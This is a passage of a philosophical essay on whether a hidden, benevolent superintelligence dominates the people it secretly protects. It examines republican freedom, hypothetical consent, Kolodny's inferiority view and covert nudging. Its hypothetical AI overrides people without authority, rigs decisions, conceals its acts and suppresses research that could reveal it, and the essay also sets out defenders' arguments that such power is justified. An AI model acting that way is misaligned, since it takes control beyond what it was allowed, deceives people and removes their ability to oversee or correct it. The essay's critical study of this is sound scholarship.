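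Harbour does not defend the guardian. He agrees with Pettit that a dominated person can sometimes have all the negative liberty that Carter and Kramer's theory measures, but he concludes that neither side adequately explains the liberty people lose under domination. Harbour (2010) had already defended his own conception of freedom in *Freedom as Anti-domination*, which he considers the properly liberal one.

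### Arbitrary power and arbitrary interference

A related charge is that republicans build moral judgements into their definition of freedom. If "arbitrary" means "unjustified", nobody can tell whether the biologist is unfree without first deciding whether the guardian was right to stop her. If it was right, as it may well have been, she would be free. If it was wrong, calling her unfree would only repeat that verdict without helping to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a well-known problem, because a moralized definition of arbitrary power would turn the theory of freedom into a general account of the human good.

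In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers that the charge comes from confusing an *arbitrary power of interference* with a *power of arbitrary interference*. The republican definition uses the first phrase, in which "arbitrary" describes the power. In the second phrase, it describes the interference and presumably expresses a judgement that the interference is bad.

Power can be arbitrary even when it is only used to serve people's interests. Imagine a constable who has a key to every house in town, answers to nobody, and has only ever let himself in to put out fires. Every entry was justified, but his power to interfere is arbitrary because it is unchecked. Interference can also be wrong without being arbitrary. When a school official must expel minority students, the expulsions are indefensible, but he may have no discretion over them.

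The guardian is in the constable's position. Republicans object that its power is unchecked, and we can establish that without deciding whether the biologist should have had her grant. Its defenders show that its interference is justified, which is a good reply to the charge that it interferes arbitrarily but doesn't answer the republican objection.

The confusion is easy to fall into. Pettit's own earlier phrase, a capacity to interfere "on an arbitrary basis", can be read either way. Democratic Audit, reporting Skinner's argument that mass surveillance of digital communications threatens liberty as well as privacy, writes of the state's "power of arbitrary interference". But the reason it gives is the wide discretion that officials seem to have, which is a fact about their power whether or not they have ever misused what they read.

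Even with Pettit's distinction, the theory depends partly on moral judgments about which choices are important enough to be basic liberties and how much protection is adequate. He can also judge domination to be wrong without defining it in moral terms, just as a chemist can identify a poison by its effects on the body and still think that poisoning people is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry notes that theorists can agree that domination is morally wrong without agreeing that its definition should be a moral one.

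The forced-tracking account is more open to dispute here than the control account, because it requires a view about what people's interests are, and that is often a matter of values. People can also disagree about how much control is enough, but that hardly matters in the guardian's case, since the people under the guardian have no control over it.

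## If the guardian does only what people would consent to, is its power still arbitrary?

Bob can keep the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard without dominating her, because she set the terms. Nobody set terms for the guardian, but its defenders can reply that people would have set the terms it follows if they had known what it knows. The biologist, for example, would have given up her grant if she had seen where her research was heading, and the guardian acted only once it was sure she would have.

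The defenders rely on consent in two different ways, as a standard for judging decisions and as a power to permit or forbid them. Someone who buys a coat for a friend meets the standard if the friend would have picked the same one. A woman who lends her car uses the power, because the borrower may not take the car until she agrees, however gladly she would have said yes. Hypothetical consent can serve as a standard, since anyone can compare a decision with what a person would have wanted. But to permit or forbid something, a person has to act, and the biologist did nothing. The guardian's power over her would then be as unchecked as before, even if the guardian did only what she would agree to.

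### An agreement that nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. John Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions, and he took the answer as an argument for applying those principles to real societies. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

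In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have accepted the suggestion as a rule if someone had raised it before the game, but Dworkin thinks this only shows that the rule is fair and sensible. If the player can answer the argument from fairness, he doesn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

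The guardian's defenders can point out that the man's hypothetical consent depends on ignorance, while the biologist's depends on knowledge. This makes hers better evidence of what is good for her, but it is still not an agreement, and Dworkin's point about the poker player applies to her too. Whatever would have persuaded her to stop is a reason for stopping her, and the guardian can cite that reason without mentioning her consent.

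Dworkin used hypothetical questions in his own theory of justice, as Clayton (2015) notes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*. But he objected to treating the answers as binding.

### What predicted consent can show

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent while accepting much of this. He agrees that consent has its usual effect only when someone actually gives it, just as nobody gets a medal for a race they would have won. He also develops the second half of Dworkin's complaint. Suppose the guardian may end the biologist's grant because she would consent, and she would consent because her research would lead to a pathogen that nobody could contain. Then the pathogen justifies ending the grant, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification.

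Enoch replies that hypothetical consent matters if it would justify the act whatever the person's reason for consenting. An unconscious patient might want a blood transfusion because she fears death, enjoys life, or has a philosophy paper to finish. If a doctor may give the transfusion in all these cases, but not if the patient would refuse it, then the justification depends on whether she would consent rather than on why.

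We can test this with a second biologist, who would still insist on continuing if she understood the whole danger. If the guardian would stop her as well, then the danger of the pathogen was its whole justification for stopping the first biologist, and that biologist's consent made no difference. If it would let her continue, it respects her refusal but allows a catastrophe for people who never agreed to the risk. Presumably it would stop her and appeal to everyone else's consent. That may be right, but it means the guardian never needed either biologist's consent.

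Enoch thinks hypothetical consent matters in some cases. He compares two unconscious patients who need blood and would both refuse it if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the frightened patient but at least more troubling to treat the believer, because she identifies with her commitment, while he may see his fear as something to get over. Enoch considers acting against a person's central commitments a kind of assault on the self, and he uses the term "nonalienation" for the concern to avoid it. He adds that hiding the transfusion afterwards would be much less problematic with the frightened patient than with the believer.

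A guardian could do very well by this standard. It could learn what each person cares about most deeply and avoid interfering with it, which many governments fail to do. If Enoch is right about hiding the transfusion, even the guardian's secrecy might be fairly harmless where it affects nothing that matters much to people.

But Enoch thinks autonomy also involves sovereignty, which means having the last say over what is one's own to decide. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, so her refusal doesn't stop him from living by his own values. Still, it is his dinner, and if he insists, she can't justify refusing by saying that he would have chosen otherwise under different conditions. He concludes that hypothetical consent can satisfy the concern for nonalienation but does not address the concern for sovereignty.

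Enoch believes that in politics people care both about sovereignty and about whether arrangements fit their deep commitments, but above all about sovereignty. He allows that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in a political arrangement's favour. But he says that a dictatorship that did this while giving people no say would be "still very much a dictatorship", and he calls hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority "hopeless". The guardian is almost exactly the dictatorship he describes. His argument doesn't use the republican definition of freedom, so people who reject that definition can accept his argument.

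### Knowing best and being boss

The guardian's defenders might give up on consent and instead justify its power by saying that it is right. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls this the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than her patients, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Estlund adds that nobody can consent without realizing it, since the point of requiring consent is to let people decide whether to be under an authority.

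His question has answers. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund said that some bosses are legitimate but that "because I know best" isn't a satisfactory reason. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this answer, if it is accurate, seems much better than "because there are more of us".

Caplan's reply is stronger for the guardian than for any panel of economists, because the guardian does know best. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, says that one obstacle to basing political authority on expertise is that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex issues. A superintelligence might remove that obstacle. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, go further and hold that certainty about what ought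 to happen would itself put people in a position to legitimize authority or coercion, because they could then show that a demand was well founded and not just somebody's choice. The guardian may have that certainty, but it can't show anyone that its demands are well founded while it stays hidden. Even if everyone could see that a demand was well founded, that would leave open who should enforce it, which was Estlund's question. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the same point to superintelligence, saying that anyone who proposes to give it authority must explain why superior capability confers more than useful expertise.

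Estlund himself suggests that a refusal may have no moral effect if it was wrong to refuse, which seems to help the guardian. Suppose your neighbour has helped you a great deal lately and now badly needs help cleaning his garage. If it would be wrong to turn him down, Estlund thinks you may be obliged to follow his directions there whether you agree or not. He calls this normative consent and uses it to explain why people must obey democratic laws they never agreed to. A defender could say that it would be just as wrong to refuse a guardian that prevents pandemics. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* gives this some support. It concludes that normative consent, if it worked at all, would bind people to whatever procedure best solves the moral problem, and that this procedure wouldn't be democracy.

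However, normative consent establishes authority only in Estlund's narrow sense, the power to obligate people by commanding them. He denies that this authority includes a right to coerce. The neighbour may tell you to sweep, but he may not force you to. If you wrongly refuse to lend him your car, he still may not take it. The guardian gives no commands, because nobody would know where they came from. Everything it does to people is interference, which normative consent doesn't permit.

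### Which people, and what do they know?

So far the biologist has represented everyone, but the guardian's decisions usually affect many people, who would not all give the same answer. In a hypothetical case, the guardian considers quietly ending the biologist's whole field of research in a country of ten million adults. It forecasts how many of those adults would agree if someone explained the facts and asked them.

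| Conditions of the forecast | Would agree | Would refuse | Who could check the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hear the facts today and answer at once | 62% | 3.8 million | Anyone who put the question to them |
| They hear the facts and think for a week | 80% | 2 million | Anyone who put the question and waited |
| They have full information, in the guardian's model | 97% | 300,000 | Nobody except the guardian |

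Nobody has told these people anything, so the share who have actually consented is zero.

The case for using 62% is that it describes people as they are. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions, although many people defend informed consent in medicine on the ground that autonomy requires information, perhaps more than people could absorb in a day. If Taylor is right, being better informed may make people's answers wiser without making them more autonomous.

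Enoch provides a way to choose among the conditions. He thinks idealized responses can legitimately replace real ones only if they still serve the purpose that made the real ones matter. Hypothetical water, for example, does nothing for a thirsty person. If the purpose is to respect people's deepest commitments, the week's thought seems best, because it gives people time to discover which of their objections they stand behind. An immediate answer could come from passing alarm, like the patient's fear of needles.

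Full information is risky because it might change people as well as inform them. Enoch supposes that his Christian Scientist would lose her faith if she were fully rational, but he thinks her commitment would still affect how a doctor may treat her. Some of the extra 17% in the guardian's model may be people like her, who would lose their convictions along with their mistakes. In their case, the guardian would be reporting the consent of different, wiser people.

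None of the three forecasts is relevant if the purpose is to respect people's sovereignty. At least 3.5 million of these adults would refuse today, yet count as consenting in the guardian's model. Enoch finds it "entirely ludicrous" for someone who coerces an opponent in a political dispute to say that the opponent's liberty is intact because he would accept the policy under suitable conditions.

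Each set of conditions has something in its favor, so the guardian has to choose one, and its choice can determine whether it acts. If it acts only when two-thirds of people would agree, it cannot end the research under the first forecast but can under the other two. The guardian also chooses the two-thirds rule and the wording of the question, and people might respond differently to "Should this research stop?" and "Should a hidden machine stop this research?"

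The guardian would often be judge in its own cause, which an old legal maxim forbids. If the research might one day enable people to detect the guardian, its choice between 62% and 97% would also decide whether its secret was safe. It could be sincere and still have a reason to prefer full information as the standard. Pettit objects that a paternalist imposes his own reading of people's interests. The same objection seems to apply to a guardian that imposes its own reading of their consent, since it decides both what they would say and which version of them to listen to.

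Nobody would notice if the guardian made a mistake. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge such an authority by its record without understanding its reasoning. The guardian has no record anyone could inspect, since people attribute its successes to luck and its failures to themselves. A defender may say that the guardian can test its own forecasts by predicting what people will say on many subjects and then listening. This would work for the first two rows of the table but not the third, because the guardian will never meet a fully informed person.

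Even if the 97% figure is accurate, the majority's consent doesn't cover the 300,000 people who would refuse, just as nine neighbours can't sell the tenth neighbour's house. If the measure affected each person separately, a guardian that cared about consent would have to spare those who would refuse it. But the guardian can't end a field of research for some people and keep it open for others, so it must justify itself to the 300,000 on grounds other than their consent, such as the danger of a pandemic or the size of the majority.

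The guardian might dismiss the objectors as unreasonable. Estlund thinks that some objections, such as those of people who simply want to rule others, carry no weight in justifying political power. But some of the 300,000 may object because they think strict containment would be enough, or because they distrust any power to close down a science, and neither view is crazy or vicious. Unlike citizens who lose a vote, these objectors never learn that they were in a minority, or even that there was anything to decide.

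### If the prediction is perfect

Many of these difficulties would disappear if the guardian never made mistakes and everybody agreed with it under all three sets of conditions. It would then already know that the biologist would say yes, so asking her would only cause some delay and perhaps a leak. It is hard to see what she would lose by not being asked.

Dworkin's own discussion seems to support this reply. He describes a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and who has every reason to think the man would agree to a transfusion. Dworkin accepts that this helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later condemns it after a religious conversion. He says the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because the man's will was already inclined towards the transfusion at the time. The biologist's case differs because her will was inclined towards getting her grant. But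 a defender can answer that consulting her properly would have included telling her about the pathogen, and that she would then have agreed just as surely as the bleeding man.

On the republican view, asking people for their consent gives them the decision as well as finding out what they want. Suppose that officials can forecast elections perfectly, so they stop holding them and install whoever would have won. The same candidates take office as before, but nobody has elected them, and the officials now decide each time whether to act on the forecast. If they ignore it one year, voters have no ballot count to cite against them. However accurate the forecast is, the voters have lost a power they used to have over the officials.

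A defender might reply that the biologist has power over the guardian because its forecast depends on her. If she had been inclined to refuse, it would have foreseen this and left her grant alone. So perhaps her will determines the outcome, and the forecast is only a quick way of learning what she wants. This is the best form of the reply, and it does establish that the outcome matches her will.

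But the guardian's actions match what people would consent to only because it has decided to follow its forecasts. If it decided otherwise, the biologist could do nothing to make it respect her refusal, whereas Andrea can give notice and expect her key back.

The republican answer needs a correction, because asking people what they want transfers a decision to them only if their answer binds whoever asked. A guardian could come out of hiding, ask everyone what they wanted and then do as it liked. Luck reports that Sparrow considered a superintelligence that asks people what they want and listens to their deliberations, and concluded that it would still dominate them because they could not overthrow it. Whether anything could bind a superintelligence to people's answers depends on what checks they could hold on it.

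With that correction, the answer succeeds. A perfect forecast shows what the biologist would decide, but the guardian still makes the decision, so she has lost the power to refuse. Republicans can't dismiss that loss on the grounds that she would not have refused on this occasion, though people who care only about outcomes reasonably can. Republicans hold that a master's power makes people unfree even if he never uses it, so it would be odd for them to think a person's own power worthless because she would not have used it. Cholbi describes a related wrong in paternalism. On his view, the paternalist substitutes his own presumably superior judgement for the other person's, and the wrong is worse the more mistrust he shows in her as a rational agent. The perfect predictor can hardly justify itself by saying that it mistrusts the biologist, since it knows that she would decide well, but it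 still doesn't let her decide.

A guardian that relies on predicted consent may also fail its own standard. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Some people may feel this way about the guardian. They would consent to each thing it does, but not to its acting without asking them. To do only what they would consent to, the guardian would have to start asking, and it can't do that in secret. Its defenders could claim that everyone would approve of the secrecy after hearing the reasons for it, but that would be another prediction by the guardian, this time about whether it should keep its own power.

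### The patient's proxy

People sometimes act on hypothetical consent without anyone calling it domination. When a woman is unconscious after an accident, surgeons may operate based on what her daughter says her mother would have wanted. The daughter is estimating consent, as the guardian does, though probably less accurately.

The most obvious difference is that her mother can't answer. Enoch thinks sovereignty doesn't matter in the same way when a patient is unconscious, because there is no actual decision to override. The biologist is awake and has opinions about her grant. The only reason the guardian doesn't hear them is that it prefers to stay hidden, like a doctor who keeps a patient sedated to avoid asking.

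The guardian may have good reasons to stay hidden. Explaining the danger to the biologist might involve telling her how to make the pathogen, and she might tell others. In a similar case that Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and you can't warn him in time because you don't share a language. You may hold him back, since he would agree if he knew about the bridge, but only until an interpreter arrives. The same reasoning could excuse the guardian for acting first and explaining later in an emergency, but the guardian never explains. It also doesn't cover the guardian's power over the schoolteacher's house moves and choir practice, where there is no emergency.

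The daughter's power is also open to challenge. Surgeons can ask why she thinks her mother would want the operation. A brother can object, and a court can appoint someone else. If her mother wakes up, she can demand an explanation and start making her own decisions. Rost describes a theory of government as a kind of trusteeship, in which people need not have chosen the trustee as long as it serves their interests and the arrangement can be revoked. By that standard, the daughter can be an acceptable proxy even though her mother never appointed her, but the guardian can't be an acceptable trustee, however well it serves people, because they can't revoke an arrangement they have never heard of.

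Patients who never wake up can't question or dismiss their proxies, so a defender could compare them to people under the guardian. But doctors, relatives and judges can question or dismiss a proxy on a patient's behalf. No one can do the same for people under the guardian, because everyone is in its care and nobody knows about it.

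## Can people be dominated by something they do not know exists?

A woman rents a flat. The previous tenant left a spare key with his nephew, who has kept it in a drawer for years without knowing what it opens. One day the nephew finds the address on an old label. He has no wish to use the key, but from then on he could let himself into her flat whenever he liked, with little risk of being caught. She never hears of him, and a year later she replaces the lock because it has started to stick.

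On Pettit's account, the nephew dominated the woman during that year but not before it. Domination usually becomes obvious to everyone involved and then leads to fear or deference, but Pettit holds in his 2026 paper that it does not have to. Someone may learn only afterwards that another person had the power to interfere in her basic liberties, and she will then recognise that she lacked full freedom at the time. If the nephew mentions the key to the woman ten years later, she will learn, on his view, that she was dominated during that year.

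Pettit does require the person who dominates to know that they can interfere. Before the nephew found the label, he had the material means to enter the flat, but Pettit would say that he did not yet have the power to interfere, because people cannot do at will what they don't know they can do. The woman's ignorance, by contrast, does not limit what the nephew can do to her.

The guardian knows what it can do, and people's ignorance of it doesn't make it any weaker. Being a machine doesn't exempt it either, because Pettit counts as an agent any system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. If a superintelligence took some months to work out how much it could do, it would begin to dominate the schoolteacher when it finished, and he wouldn't notice any change.

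People can also be free without noticing it. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make someone immune to a disease just by being in the blood. Laws can protect people this way because they restrain the powerful, whatever the people they protect believe. But people can't use a check that they have to operate themselves unless they know about it. Suppose the guardian left a working off switch in a public library, where everybody thought it was a broken thermostat. By the reasoning that applied to the nephew's key, people would have the means of stopping the guardian but not the power to stop it. So the guardian seems unable to give people control over it while remaining hidden from all of them.

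### A slave who does not know he is a slave

Other republicans agree with Pettit about ignorance, at least in the standard cases. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, asks whether women and members of racial minorities who live in fear of attack are unfree because they feel unfree. She starts from the republican view that feeling unfree is neither necessary nor sufficient for being unfree. A slave who doesn't know he is a slave is still unfree, and a free woman who wrongly believes she is a slave is still free. Laborde quotes a 2008 passage in which Skinner says that people who reflect on their servitude will probably come to feel unfree, but that they are unfree because of "the mere fact of living in subjection to arbitrary power". This is closer to Pettit's view than Skinner's earlier footnote was, since the footnote tied the loss of liberty to people's awareness of their dependence.

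The ignorant slave is an easier case than the guardian, however, because his master, the other masters and the courts all know he is a slave. Their knowledge matters under Laborde's own definition of domination as subjection to another person's will when laws and social norms robustly empower that will. A slaveholder cannot keep people in slavery by his own strength. He relies on others to help him or look away, and he can expect them to because the system is public knowledge. Laborde leaves aside "fantastical scenarios" of dominators with superhuman abilities, so her definition doesn't cover a machine that nobody has heard of.

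But she requires social backing because few human beings can subject others to their power without it, whereas the guardian needs no help. She also allows that a powerful state might dominate other states even if no system of rules supported it. Someone who accepts her reasons could therefore count the guardian as an unusual kind of dominator, though this extends her account beyond the cases she meant it for.

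### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

Kolodny raises a deeper challenge in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. He thinks republicans identify the right cases, such as slavery, but misdescribe what is wrong with them. In his view, people object to being placed below other people, and only secondarily, if at all, to being exposed to another's will.

Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains how Kolodny argues for this. Kolodny begins with two familiar kinds of claim that people have on one another. Claims to improvement are claims to have others make one's situation better, and claims against invasion concern what others may do to one's body and perhaps one's property. He then imagines an ideal state that satisfies every claim to improvement and uses force only where justified. People still seem to have some special complaint about being under it. Kolodny conjectures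 that the complaint is about inferiority, because even an ideal state puts some people above others.

Pettit presents Kolodny as holding that unequal power is not enough for subordination. Somebody must also register the inequality. The stronger person can do this by exercising the power or by endorsing it, for instance by accepting placating gifts. The weaker person can do it by submitting to the power, which includes feeling afraid or being grateful for leniency. Both must also be natural persons in a genuine relationship. Kolodny thinks it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body, and *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) repeats that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors. Kolodny suggests that the distaste for inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals,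 transformed by human symbols and self-consciousness. If so, it is unsurprising that the distaste concerns other people rather than institutions or machines.

On this view the guardian subordinates nobody, because the schoolteacher doesn't submit to it, they have no relationship in any ordinary sense, and it is not a person. The last reason matters most, since a machine would not count as people's superior even if it announced itself and they knelt to it. A human ruler who hid in a bunker and relished his secret power might still count, because although Pettit adds that the stronger party's exercise or endorsement of power must "presumably" register with the weaker, not all the conditions he quotes from Kolodny include this requirement.

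That restriction seems too strict, since people kneeling to a machine look much like subordinates. Kolodny could drop it for artificial individuals without giving up much. But then the guardian would be worse if it revealed itself, because people could begin to fear and thank it. On Kolodny's view, the secrecy that republicans object to would spare people a form of inferiority.

Kolodny claims that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer, in etymology and common usage, to subordination to a person. Pettit thinks this is quite wrong, because a *dominus* is someone who has a certain power over others. People who know of this power will probably rank the master above his servants, but the servants' main complaint is surely that they are vulnerable to him. Pettit also returns to Nora and Torvald, arguing that if subordination were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely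 goodwilled and perhaps even regret his power over her, and the law that gave him the power could stay as it was.

These answers show that domination is a distinct complaint. Showing that it is the more important one is harder, because the usual examples involve both complaints. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the paradigms of domination as slavery, tyranny and men's domination of women in patriarchal societies. In all of these, people generally know who the masters are. The case of the concealed guardian is a useful test because it separates power from rank.

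The guardian has improved the schoolteacher's situation by protecting him from disasters, and it has not invaded his body or property or made him anybody's inferior. If something still seems wrong with his position, Kolodny's own method requires a further complaint to explain it, and Pettit can supply one. If nothing seems wrong, perhaps people disliked kind masters because they were superior *people*. Kolodny could also say that anyone who feels uneasy is imagining the guardian as a hidden lord and reacting as they would to a human hierarchy. This is hard to rule out, and it weakens the support Pettit can draw from the unease.

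Kolodny can still object to the guardian. According to Pettit, he concedes that being subject to "alien power", the power of any will other than one's own, may be objectionable, although he finds inferiority the more salient and intuitive complaint. He also thinks that interference consists of invading someone's body or property, or leaving her with a worse choice than she is entitled to. The biologist was presumably entitled to a review that nobody had rigged, so she has a complaint on Kolodny's terms, and someone whose memories the guardian erased would have a stronger one. Kolodny remarks that the state is other people "when the robes and badges are stripped away", and he could object in the same way to a few engineers who were secretly steering the guardian. If there are no engineers, the schoolteacher can complain only about alien power.

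In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Icardi defends Dorothea Gädeke's version of republicanism, on which someone's ability to interfere with you is domination only if it rests on a robust, structural asymmetry of power. Kolodny, in his 2025 replies, calls concerns about domination "an unstable amalgam" of concerns about invasion and about social hierarchy. He quotes Gädeke's claim that a woman may avoid depending on any particular man and still depend on sexist norms that nobody in particular controls, and replies that it is hard to make sense of domination without "some person, group, or thing that dominates". The guardian meets this condition, since it is a definite thing even though nobody can point to it. Gädeke's view may offer a better reason to deny that the guardian dominates people, because no social role or norm gives it its position. But its power is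 about as robust as power could be, and it would be strange to excuse it because it doesn't need society's support.

### The harms that depend on knowing

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit gave three reasons for wanting non-domination as well as non-interference. People at another's mercy live with anxiety, because they cannot tell when interference will come. They have to defer strategically, placating the powerful and staying out of their way. And they lose standing, since everyone knows they are in somebody's power. Laborde similarly describes people in servitude as living in permanent uncertainty, ingratiating themselves and scaling back their ambitions.

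Almost all of these harms disappear when nobody knows about the master. The schoolteacher does not worry about the guardian and cannot flatter it, because he does not know it exists. He also keeps his standing. In the 1997 account, a person loses standing through shared awareness that he is vulnerable, and nobody is aware that the schoolteacher is.

People may still trim their ambitions to suit a guardian they do not know exists. The biologist gave up her virus project after one refusal. If the guardian secretly made all such projects fail, a generation of biologists might conclude that the subject was a dead end and stop proposing it. They would have adjusted their ambitions to the guardian's wishes as thoroughly as any courtier, while believing they were responding to evidence about viruses.

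The eyeball test gives a less clear result, because it concerns people's reasons for fear or deference, not their feelings. Someone walking on thin ice has a reason to turn back even if the ice looks solid, and people under the guardian could likewise have a reason to defer that they cannot see. Most of them would gain nothing by deferring, but a statistician who notices that too many disasters have narrowly failed to happen could. If she values her project, she has good reason not to investigate why, because the guardian will end any research that threatens its secret. In her case the test shows the guardian's power, although she could not apply the test without knowing about the guardian.

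Laborde, citing Frank Lovett and Pettit, notes that failing the eyeball test may be a symptom of domination but is not domination itself. If that is right, people under a hidden guardian could be dominated while showing very few symptoms, and it is better to look directly at what the guardian can do to them.

### How secrecy can interfere

The schoolteacher cannot ask the guardian to leave because it hides from him. By hiding, it may also misrepresent the options he does know about, which would be interference on Pettit's definition.

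The biologist's case is fairly clear, and the deception continues beyond her first application. Her rejection letter leads her to believe that the panel judged her proposal too weak. She considers strengthening it and applying again next year, believing that a panel would decide, when in fact the guardian would stop her again.

In the schoolteacher's case, it is hard to tell whether the guardian's silence misrepresents anything. He thinks he can move house if he likes, but he can move only if the guardian doesn't object. Pettit counts writing to a newspaper by letter and by email as the same option if the difference doesn't matter to the writer or by convention. Applying this test to the schoolteacher is an inference from Pettit's remark, but it gives a reasonable result. If he would care about needing a hidden being's permission, he is wrong about his options, and the guardian deliberately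 keeps him wrong. If he wouldn't care, moving freely and moving with the guardian's permission count as the same option, as letter and email do.

Failing to correct a mistake is often not deception, as a defender might point out. Nobody deceives a stranger by not telling him that his train is late. But the guardian also makes its interventions look like luck, and it may have to discourage people like the statistician. That makes it closer to a liar than to a silent bystander, so it probably interferes with everyone who would mind having a guardian, even those whose plans it never touches.

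### Hidden nudges and a watchful person

The guardian mostly works by small adjustments, and political theorists have argued for years about a similar practice by governments, called nudging. Nudging means influencing people's decisions by changing how options appear to them, without changing the options or their costs. An employer who enrols everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them to save.

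*The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) examines the objection that nudging subjects people to "alien control", which Schmidt defines as power to influence a person's life when that person does not control the power. Critics argue that people can control a power only if it is transparent to them, and that nudges by their nature cannot be transparent. They conclude that a government that may nudge holds alien control over its citizens. Schmidt accepts that control requires transparency but denies that nudges have to be opaque.

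Schmidt requires only that a watchful person could, with reasonable effort, detect a particular nudge and understand the intention behind it. Most buyers do not know which safety rules shaped their car, for example, but they could find out. Schmidt contrasts this with an example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging, in which a government openly announces that it will use subliminal advertising against violent crime. Citizens would know about the programme but could not monitor the messages. By this standard, people would have to be able to trace the guardian's particular acts as well as know that it exists.

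The guardian nudged the reviewer of the biologist's grant by putting a genuine paper in front of him, and he remained free to give her a high score. A watchful reviewer who wondered why he had come across it that evening would find an innocent explanation, because the guardian had supplied one. Unlike a badly labelled government nudge, which may escape attention by accident, the guardian's nudges are designed to escape detection by the watchful people Schmidt relies on.

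Schmidt cites preliminary evidence against a common defence of secrecy, that nudges stop working once people know about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues found that telling people about a default did not make it less effective when they were deciding on advance directives, the documents that set out what medical care they would want. Some people say in surveys that they would reject a nudge they noticed, even one that suited them. Schmidt thinks that if openness makes nudges less effective, governments should accept that. This leaves the guardian little excuse for secret nudges towards saving or healthy eating, but it doesn't answer the worry that an honest explanation to the biologist would include instructions for making a pathogen.

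Schmidt treats transparency as necessary for control but not sufficient. He also says that control need not be active. A rider controls her horse without touching the reins if it is going where she wants and she would pull them if it turned. A defender of the guardian might say that people control it in the same way, since it already does what they want. But people who don't know the guardian exists would not try to correct it if it changed course, even if they had good reason to.

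Schmidt argues that private companies already hold alien control over consumers, because their nudges are usually opaque and outside democratic control, though he grants that some of these nudges are good for people. The guardian's nudges may all be good for people, but in the respects that matter to Schmidt, the guardian is still more like these companies than like the accountable government he defends.

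### A hidden guardian and an open one

Imagine a second guardian with the same abilities and the same goodwill, which everybody knows about. Nothing forces it to listen to anyone.

| | Hidden guardian | Open guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Power to interfere at will | Almost unlimited | The same |
| Anxiety about its power | None | Likely for some people |
| Strategic deference | None, except by accident | Likely, as Sparrow expects |
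| Loss of standing | None that anyone perceives | Everyone knows that everyone is in its power |
| Misrepresented options | Built into the secrecy | Avoidable |
| Could a watchful person trace its acts? | No | Yes, if it explains them |
| Known rules that bind it (Lovett) | Impossible, since nobody knows there is anything to bind | Possible, if something could enforce them |
| Objecting | Nobody knows there is anything to object to | People can object, and it can ignore them |
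| Resisting or leaving | Nobody thinks of trying | People can try, and will fail if it wants them to |
| Subordination (Kolodny) | None | None as he defines it, though people may well submit |

The open guardian makes people's lives more uncomfortable than a hidden one would, but has no more power over them. Its openness mostly helps by letting people attempt things that may not succeed. Once they know the facts, they could object, and a benevolent guardian would at least listen and might be persuaded. They could also discuss their situation and decide together what to ask for.

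On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, a person can end her subordination by refusing to submit, through indifference or defiance, even though the power over her remains. People under the open guardian could at least do this. People under the hidden guardian neither submit nor refuse to, because they don't know it exists.

### Can an unnoticed unfreedom harm anyone?

Someone may accept all this and still ask why it matters. If nobody ever finds out about the guardian, its power causes no fear or humiliation, and the schoolteacher's life feels just as it would if he had no master.

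The objection is weakest when the guardian acts. The biologist noticed that she had lost her grant but was mistaken about why, and that mistake shaped what she did next. Even when a victim notices nothing, most people think that some secret acts wrong her. A landlord who steams open his tenants' letters wrongs them even if he reseals the letters so well that they never find out.

The schoolteacher is more like the tenant of a landlord who could read the letters and never does. Pettit's remark about learning afterwards helps somewhat here. If the schoolteacher discovered the guardian next year, he would probably object to its power over him in the past as well as in the future. If domination were bad only because of how it feels, he would have no complaint about the years when he felt nothing. A defender can reply that his shock next year wouldn't show that he is harmed this year, and that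 he will never find out anyway. This reply has some force, since people also get upset when they learn of past dangers that never harmed them.

Whether the guardian's unused power harms the schoolteacher depends on what counts as harm. It does him no harm if only experiences can be good or bad for a person, but it may harm him a great deal if it is also bad for people when something they care about fails to be true. Many people want to run their own lives, not just to feel that they do. If the schoolteacher wanted this, he would be failing to get it every day, just as a man who wants a faithful wife fails to get one if she is unfaithful, even if he never finds out.

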